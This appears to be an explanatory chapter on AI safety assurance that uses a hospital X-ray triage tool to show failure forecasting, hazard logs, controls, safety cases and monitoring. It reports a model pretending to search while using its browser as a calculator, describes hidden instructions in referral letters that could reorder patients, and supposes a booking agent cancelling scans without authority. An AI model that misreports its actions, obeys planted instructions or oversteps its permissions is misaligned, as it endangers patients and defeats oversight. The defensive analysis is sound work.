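In one example, a model has to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information. Two thousand ordinary runs typically produce no failures, but the altered model failed in 124 of 1,024. Across all tasks, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates from direct counts. Of the other four, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high. The study covered one small model, fixed inputs and short pieces of code. The method also needs full access to the word probabilities of both versions, which the provider of the X-ray tool might not get from its supplier.

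Williams and colleagues forecast more ordinary failures by replaying real conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and used a grader to count misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they committed to their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

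The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse. The researchers expected the model to use its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Overall, their forecasts were no better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. But their forecasts were closer than that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of behaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where accuracy matters more. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

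The choice of score affects how good such forecasts look. Under squared error, an estimate of one in 1,000 looks excellent even if the true rate is one in a million. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score that depends mainly on the ratio between the estimate and the true rate, can penalise underestimates more heavily, and still works if the estimate is zero.

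### Counts without exposure are not rates

After release, a provider can count real failures, but to get a failure rate it must divide that count by exposure, meaning how much people used the system. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with disengagements of self-driving cars tested on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from self-driving mode, not a crash.

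| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles, compared with Zoox's 98,000. The low rate doesn't prove that Waymo's cars were the safest, since a car can behave dangerously without anyone taking over. Cruise's rate clearly fell over time, by 7% a month. Waymo's seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts varied so much that the fall could be due to chance.

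For the X-ray tool, exposure should be the number of patients with a collapsed lung, not the number of X-rays. A hospital that reports 12 misses among 1,000 such patients has a lower miss rate than one that reports six among 100. The provider also needs to know how each hospital looks for misses, because a hospital that checks more carefully will find more. Pan and colleagues use incident reports without exposure data to classify causes, but not to estimate rates.

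### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Some of the worst failures have never happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate their probability. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks such a failure into steps, estimates the probability of each step and combines them. Touzet and colleagues argue that developers of advanced AI need both scenarios and estimates, because scenarios alone can't support decisions about trade-offs and estimates alone give an incomplete picture.

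Suppose the provider turns the X-ray tool into an agent that can book scans, and worries that it might cancel a patient's scan without authority. The agent never tried this in 30,000 test tasks, so the provider assumes an upper limit of one attempt in 10,000. Experts judge that the permission check would fail to stop one attempt in 100, and that staff would overlook one wrongly cancelled scan in five. With 100,000 tasks a year:

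100,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/5 = 0.02 lost scans a year

That is one every 50 years. But if someone gave the agent an administrator's account, the permission check would stop nothing and the estimate would rise to two a year. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on AI risk for often overlooking such dependencies.

The experts may also disagree. If three of them put the chance that the permission check fails at one in 10, one in 100 and one in 1,000, the estimates range from 0.2 to 0.002 lost scans a year. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.074 lost scans a year, which depends almost entirely on the most pessimistic expert. Touzet and colleagues recommend using structured methods to collect expert judgements, checking how accurate the experts are, and reporting uncertainty explicitly.

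Even without numbers, a manager who releases the agent has implicitly decided that the risk is small enough. A written numerical estimate lets others challenge the assumptions behind that decision. The calculation also shows where more evidence would help most. Here the provider should test the permission check before it pays for another 30,000 agent tasks.

The argument against quantitative estimates is that they can look like measurements when they are mostly opinion. Developers have little historical data on advanced AI and don't fully understand how their models work. Experts can be badly wrong, as they were in predicting how much AI would help novices in the biology trial. The total also leaves out any scenario that nobody has thought of, however likely it is. Touzet and colleagues accept that quantitative estimates are not always feasible or appropriate, and that many organisations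 use descriptive categories instead.

Probability estimates are most defensible for comparing designs and finding weak assumptions. They are much less convincing as proof that a catastrophe is rare enough to accept, especially if choosing different experts would change the decision. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probabilistic estimates with fixed requirements. For the booking agent, a fixed requirement would be that the hospital's system gives it no way to cancel a scan. The provider would have to verify that restriction but would no longer need to estimate how often the agent might try to cancel one.

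## Tracing each hazard to its controls and tests

If the booking agent must not be able to cancel a scan, someone has to write that requirement down, build the restriction and test it. A new engineer may later remove the restriction because it looks pointless, but that is less likely if the hazard log links the restriction to the risk of a patient losing a scan.

### From hazard to residual risk

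A complete entry in the log has six links. Here they are for the patient with a slow-growing tumour, whose X-ray ranks below every new emergency:

1. **Hazard:** a rank that lets an image wait indefinitely.
2. **Cause:** the specification sets no maximum wait.
3. **Safety requirement:** the tool must move any image that has been unread for 48 hours to the top of the queue.
4. **Risk control:** a timer in the queue software.
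5. **Verification:** engineers run 1,000 simulated images through the queue, restart the software halfway, and check that every image moves on time.
6. **Residual risk:** a patient may still get worse within the 48 hours, or wait longer because the radiologists are overloaded.

The requirement describes what must happen, and the control is one way to achieve it. Keeping them separate lets the provider replace the timer without repeating the whole analysis.

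The draft standard prEN 18228, in the text from iTeh Standards, defines verification as confirmation through objective evidence that specified requirements have been fulfilled. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. Verification can't show whether the requirement itself is right, so the timer would pass its test even if 48 hours were far too long.

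### Is the control in place, and does it work?

A control can be in place and working correctly without lowering the risk. Suppose the radiologists can read only 250 of the roughly 274 X-rays that arrive each day. At first, 24 images a day would reach the time limit, and the timer would move them to the top of the queue. They would displace others, which would reach the limit two days later. After about three weeks, images past the limit would take up all the radiologists' time, and new emergencies would have to wait behind them.

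Engineers can test the software to confirm that the timer works. To find out whether the timer lowers the risk, the provider has to replay real queues with realistic staffing and compare how long patients wait with and without the timer. The provider might place overdue images just below the urgent ones and alert the hospital when the backlog grows.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*. They expect an assessment to confirm both that appropriate safety measures exist and that there is evidence they work.

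### Why warnings come last

Providers should choose controls in a fixed order of preference. According to VDE, EN 18228 puts inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. Article 9 of the AI Act lists the same three kinds of measure and requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible.

For example, the provider has tested the X-ray tool only on adults, but the hospital also treats children. The provider has three options:

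- **Safer design:** train and test the image model on children's X-rays too, so that it ranks them as reliably as adults'.
- **Protective measure:** make the tool check the patient's date of birth and send children's images to a radiologist without a rank.
- **Information:** write "adults only" in the manual.

Suppose the hospital X-rays 2,000 children a year. If staff remember the warning 95% of the time, 100 children still get an unreliable rank. An automatic check that fails only when the date of birth is missing, which happens in one of every 1,000 images, would reduce that number to two.

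A warning comes last because it works only if each person reads it, remembers it and acts on it every time, even at the end of a night shift. It is also the hardest control to verify, because the provider can easily check that the warning is in the manual but would have to watch staff at work to find out whether it changes what they do.

The best option may take too long, because collapsed lungs are rarer in children and collecting enough images could take years. A programmer could add the age check in a week, so the provider could release the tool with the check and work on the design later. The provider still has to tell the hospital about the remaining risks, but that information should supplement the other controls instead of replacing them.

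### A hazard log for the X-ray tool

This small hazard log has one row for each class of failure. In every row the hazard is a rank too low for the patient's condition. The log is shown in two halves, starting with the causes and controls:

| Row | Class | Cause | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Functional failure | The image model shrinks each X-ray, so it misses thin rims of air | A new image model that works at higher resolution | Image model lead |
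| D1 | Data-induced failure | The training set has few images from scanner B | More training images from scanner B; until the tool passes the test, scanner B's images go straight to a radiologist | Data lead |
| I1 | Interaction-induced failure | Radiologists hurry through low-ranked images | The tool shows all non-urgent images in order of arrival and hides their scores | Usability lead |
| A1 | Adversarial misuse | A hidden instruction in one patient's letter pushes another patient down the queue | The language model can only fill in a list of symptoms, and ordinary software works out the rank | Security lead |

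The other half gives the requirements and tests:

| Row | Requirement | Test | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The tool misses at most 10% of small collapsed lungs | 300 X-rays of small collapsed lungs, each confirmed by a CT scan | At most 21 missed |
| D1 | The tool misses at most 5% of collapsed lungs on scanner B | 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs from scanner B, one per patient | At most 8 missed |
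| I1 | Radiologists find at least 60% of the collapsed lungs that the tool misses | 50 X-rays that the tool missed, mixed into a simulated queue | At least 37 found |
| A1 | A hidden instruction changes the rank of at most 1% of letters | 300 letters, each with and without a different hidden instruction | No changed ranks |

The thresholds are stricter than the requirements because a tool that falls short of a requirement could pass by luck. A tool that missed exactly 10% of small collapsed lungs would miss 30 out of 300 on average, and would have less than a 5% chance of missing 21 or fewer. For A1, the threshold follows from the 3/n bound, but the result covers only the kinds of instruction that the testers tried.

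A full log would also give the risk before and after each control. In row I1, about three patients a year suffer serious harm when radiologists find only 40% of the tool's misses. If the control raises that share to 60%, the residual risk is about two patients a year.

The rows affect one another. When the new image model from F1 arrives, the collapsed lungs it still misses will probably be the hardest to see. Radiologists may then find fewer than 60% of them, even if they work as carefully as before. The team therefore has to repeat the I1 test with the new model's misses.

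### Checking the log in both directions

The team should follow the links forwards, from each hazard to a control and a test, and backwards, from each test to a hazard.

The team traces **forwards** to find hazards without a tested control. Suppose the risk estimate assumes that a nurse checks the oxygen level of every waiting patient once an hour. The log lists this as a control, with no test and no owner at the hospital. If the nurses check every three hours, the estimate is too low. The provider can ask the hospital to measure how often nurses check, or leave the control out of the estimate.

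The team traces **backwards** to find tests that aren't linked to any hazard. It might find one that checks whether the tool scores each image within two seconds, but nobody remembers why it was added. The test may be unnecessary, or the engineer who wrote it may have worried that slow scores would leave new images unranked on a busy evening. In that case, if the log has no row for late scores, the team has found a missing hazard.

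The links should extend to the data. ISO/PAS 8800, the document on AI safety in cars, emphasises a two-way link between each AI safety requirement and the corresponding requirements for the dataset, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. In the X-ray tool's case, if a clinic withdrew permission to use its images, the data lead could follow the link from those images to D1 and see that the model might no longer meet the requirement for scanner B.

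Software can find an empty cell in the log, but a person has to judge whether a link makes sense. For example, if a team linked D1 to a test on scanner A, the log would still pass an automatic check that every hazard has a test.

### A hazard created by a control

The temporary control in D1 creates a new hazard. Scanner B produces about 10,000 X-rays a year, mostly of patients with nothing urgent. Radiologists now read about 5,900 flagged images a year ahead of the rest. If they also prioritize all of scanner B's images, the number rises to about 15,300, counting once those the tool would have flagged anyway. A patient with a collapsed lung on scanner A may then wait behind several routine images from scanner B.

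This side effect needs its own row in the log. One control would be a separate list for scanner B with its own radiologist. The test could replay the ten busiest evenings of last winter and check that no urgent patient on scanner A waits longer than before. The team should look for side effects before it approves any control, because D1 on its own would seem to have solved the problem.

### Where the numbers in a requirement come from

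A requirement should follow from the harm that the provider is willing to accept. With the earlier limit of two seriously harmed patients a year at each hospital, it can work backwards:

1. One in ten undetected collapsed lungs leads to serious harm, so at most 20 a year can go undetected.
2. Radiologists find 60% of the tool's misses, so the tool can miss at most 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50.
3. The hospital sees 1,000 collapsed lungs a year, so the tool can miss at most 5% of them.

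If radiologists found only 40% of the misses, the tool could miss at most 33 a year, or 3.3%. The tool's limit therefore depends on the result of the I1 test.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) reason similarly about a stop-sign detector in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. They start with the number of signs a car could acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, which could be set by comparison with a careful human driver. They then account for how many signs the car will encounter and how many video frames will show each one.

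They also limit false detections, because a car that brakes for an imaginary sign may be hit from behind. The chance of a false detection must be below 1% in each frame. At 30 frames a second, a detector at that limit would report an imaginary sign about every three seconds. The limit can be safe only if another part of the car waits until several frames show the sign before it brakes. That part needs its own requirement. The errors must also not persist across frames, since a tree that looks like a stop sign in one frame may also look like one in the next.

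Finally, Paterson and colleagues translate these limits into a requirement that mean average precision, a score machine learning engineers use, be at least 0.90. The score combines missed signs, false detections and location errors. A good score could hide a weakness in one of these, so the developers also have to show that reaching 0.90 guarantees the original limits are met.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework* derives nine requirements for a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard arises on an ordinary road that runs beside a motorway. The car mistakes this road for the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car may then leave its lane and hit something.

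Under ISO 26262, this hazard's ranks for severity, exposure and controllability add up to 6, so it needs only ordinary quality management. Under ISO 21448, it needs further study because its severity and controllability are both above zero. A company that used only the ISO 26262 rating could have dropped the hazard.

The analysis begins with one general requirement, that the car must use different kinds of sensing to confirm where it is. It then adds measurable requirements from several sources:

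| Source | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Desired properties, such as robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is up to 5 metres off |
| Safety analysis | If confidence falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds |
| Known weaknesses | The car checks its camera and satellite positioning every 10 minutes |
| Measures outside the car | The car updates its map at least every 24 hours |

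After testing, the developers estimate the remaining risk and compare it with a target, such as one undesired event per million kilometres. If the risk is too high, they tighten the requirements, for example by raising the confidence threshold to 0.85.

The method is sound, but the example has gaps. None of the nine requirements mentions roads beside motorways, where the hazard arises. A car could meet the average accuracy target and still fail on most of these roads. Raising the confidence threshold wouldn't help if the car were wrong with high confidence. One requirement also specifies at least 99% accuracy and at most one false classification in ten hours. If the car makes five classifications a second, 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 false ones in that time. A tester would have to find out what counts as one classification before running the test. The paper presents the list as a proof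 of concept, but a real team could find the first gap by tracing each requirement back to the hazard.

Skoglund and colleagues studied an AI model that estimates how full an electric car's battery is. The worst hazard arises when the estimate is too low, because the car could then overcharge the battery, which might overheat and release gas into the cabin.

One proposed control is a simple non-AI monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block unsafe estimates. The strictest requirements can then apply to the monitor, which is much easier to check than the model. This works only if the monitor can intervene in every kind of failure. Otherwise, the model keeps some safety requirements of its own.

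They therefore started with the ways an ordinary sensor can fail, such as giving readings that are out of range, shifted, stuck or oscillating. They assigned the corresponding safety measures to the monitor or the model, and chose suitable tests. In one test, they forced single bits in the model's input data to stay at 0 or 1. Faults in the voltage data changed the estimates most. Bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most, but those temperature faults changed the estimates least. A team therefore can't judge how dangerous a fault is from the input alone.

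The experiment shows that the model needs protection, but Skoglund and colleagues leave testing whether the monitor provides it for future work. If the model and the monitor read the same voltage sensor, a stuck sensor could give both the same wrong reading. The data also came from discharging batteries, whereas overcharging happens during charging. The researchers expect similar results there. A provider with this evidence could record the monitor as a proposed control, but should not yet lower its estimate of the risk.

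### Safety cases

A hazard log lists the evidence for each hazard separately, and a safety case combines that evidence into an argument that the whole system is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A safety case for the X-ray tool at one hospital would therefore not automatically apply at another.

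Here is a small part of one, based on row A1:

- **Claim:** hidden instructions in referral letters do not create an unacceptable risk to other patients.
- **Argument:** the language model can only fill in a list of symptoms. An instruction can therefore affect the rank only by adding a false symptom, and the tool limits how far a letter alone can raise an image.
- **Evidence:** an engineer confirmed that the language model has no access to the ranks. None of the 300 hidden instructions changed a rank. In a replay of old queues, ten false urgent ranks a year delayed no other urgent patient by more than two minutes.
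- **Assumption:** no clinic puts such an instruction into its letter template.

Writing the assumption down lets the hospital check it. If the hospital finds 50 letters with the same odd sentence, the argument no longer holds.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is the first version of a method for building safety cases for machine learning components. In six stages, the team defines the scope, sets the requirements, prepares the data, trains the model, verifies it and puts it into the whole system. Each stage has a template for part of the safety argument. The 2025 version, which includes the stop sign example, is mainly for conventional models that learn from labelled examples. The provider could use it for the image model but would have to adapt it for the language model.

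Developers of the most advanced AI models have also begun to use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. A safety case is easier to build for the X-ray tool because it has one purpose and a limited set of outputs.

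OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. It describes layers of protection for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. One control can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a good example of a measurable requirement, because anyone with access can time it. Whether it lowers the risk enough depends on how much damage a model could do in 35 seconds and how quickly someone gives the order.

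### Can complete tracing hide a poor analysis?

A provider may fill in every cell of the log and still miss the worst hazard. A tidy log may even make this more likely, because reviewers see that every listed hazard has a test and stop looking for others. NSF similarly says of the ISO guidance for medical devices that a well-formatted risk file citing every clause might not withstand serious scrutiny.

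The main AMLAS argument has the same weakness. It assumes that the earlier safety analysis identified the right requirements. If nobody realised that the X-ray tool might rank children, a team could follow all six stages correctly and never test the tool on a child.

Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that teams sometimes write these arguments to document decisions they have already made. Their framework aims for completeness by dividing a vehicle's safety case into 15 stages of development and use, with six factors for each, such as people, methods and tools. This produces 90 claims before anyone has considered a particular hazard, so a team could support all of them and still miss a hazard such as the road beside the motorway.

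The best reply is to have people look for reasons the argument is wrong. Chen and colleagues use Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers add **defeaters**, or counterarguments to a claim. The team must refute each defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. For row A1, a reviewer might point out that a doctor could invent a symptom instead of hiding an instruction. The 300-letter test doesn't cover this, so the team would have to add another control or accept the risk.

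The defeaters found also depend on what reviewers can think of, so at least one reviewer should come from outside the team. A radiologist from another hospital might ask what happens when a referral letter is in Polish, a case the team may not have considered if it works with English letters every day.

Complete tracing is not evidence of a good analysis, but tracing is still worth doing despite this objection. A poor analysis without links is just as dangerous, and it is harder to criticise because an outsider can't tell which hazards the team considered or which test was meant to deal with them.

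### What reopens the log after release

A test result applies to the system that the team tested. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a changed AI system needs new approval before it goes back into operation, and ISO lists retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment together in its contents. For the X-ray tool, these events should reopen the log:

| Event | What could have changed | What the team should do |
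|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the image model | The new model may miss cases that the old one found | Repeat F1 and D1, then I1 with the new model's misses |
| The supplier releases a new version of the language model | It may extract other symptoms or obey instructions that the old version ignored | Repeat A1 and compare the ranks of 1,000 old letters |
| The hospital updates its records software | Letters may arrive late, shortened or in another format | Repeat the HAZOP and the tests for that connection |
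| Someone changes the store of hospital guidelines | The tool may apply an outdated rule or lose a current one | Test it with questions whose answers have changed |
| Scanner B's share of patients reaches the alarm level | The average miss rate rises although the software is the same | Recalculate the risk and consider new controls |
| A patient comes to harm, or nearly does | The log may lack a cause, or a control may have failed | Find the matching row or add one |

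The provider should decide how to respond before any of this happens. Where monitoring after release matters for safety, NSF notes that manufacturers following the ISO guidance should define in their risk management plan what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version and how often to check for drift. They should also track the versions of the device, model, training data and test data. Without a rule for returning to an earlier version, a team that has spent three months on a new model will be tempted to keep it running while looking for an explanation.

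A supplier might update its language model overnight without notice, under the same name. The contract should forbid this, but the provider can also run the same 200 letters through the model every morning. If many symptoms in the output change at once, that suggests the model has changed.

Repeating the tests takes little work once the provider has labelled the X-rays, but each repetition makes the results less reliable. If developers train ten versions and release the one that scores best on the 300 scanner B images, it may have done so by chance. The provider should therefore use one set of images to choose a version and another for the final test.

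### What monitoring must record

After an incident, the team has to reconstruct what the tool did and why. Mui and colleagues recommend preserving the input, the output, the version of the tool, the user's role, the clinical context, what the user saw on the screen, and any logs. For each X-ray, the provider could record:

- the hospital, the scanner and the time of arrival;
- the versions of both models, the queue software and the guidelines;
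- the referral letter as the language model received it, and the symptoms it extracted;
- the image score, the rank, and every change of rank with its time and cause;
- when a radiologist opened the image and when one signed the report;
- what the radiologist found, and any later correction.

With these records, the team could tell the four rows of the log apart. If a collapsed lung was ranked too low, the scanner's name may point to D1, while a strange sentence in the letter may point to A1. If the radiologist signed the report after four seconds, the team should look at I1.

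Mui and colleagues would record missing information, such as which model version ranked the image, as a limitation and, where relevant, as a weakness that needs its own corrective action. A review can still go ahead using what the staff remember.

The provider should record near misses as well as injuries. Only two or three patients are seriously harmed each year, so it could take years to notice from injuries alone that the tool had become worse. But the tool misses about 50 collapsed lungs a year at each hospital, and radiologists eventually find many of them. The provider can learn from these cases how the tool failed without anyone having to be hurt.

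Under the AI Act's definition, as reproduced by iTeh Standards, a death is a serious incident if the AI system led to it "directly or indirectly". The provider therefore can't ignore a death just because a radiologist also overlooked the collapsed lung.

Monitoring can create a hazard too. A central store of referral letters from 50 hospitals would attract thieves, and staff could misuse it. The provider could leave each letter at its hospital and keep only a reference number and the extracted symptoms. That control would need a row in the log, with a test to check that an investigator can still retrieve the right letter a year later.
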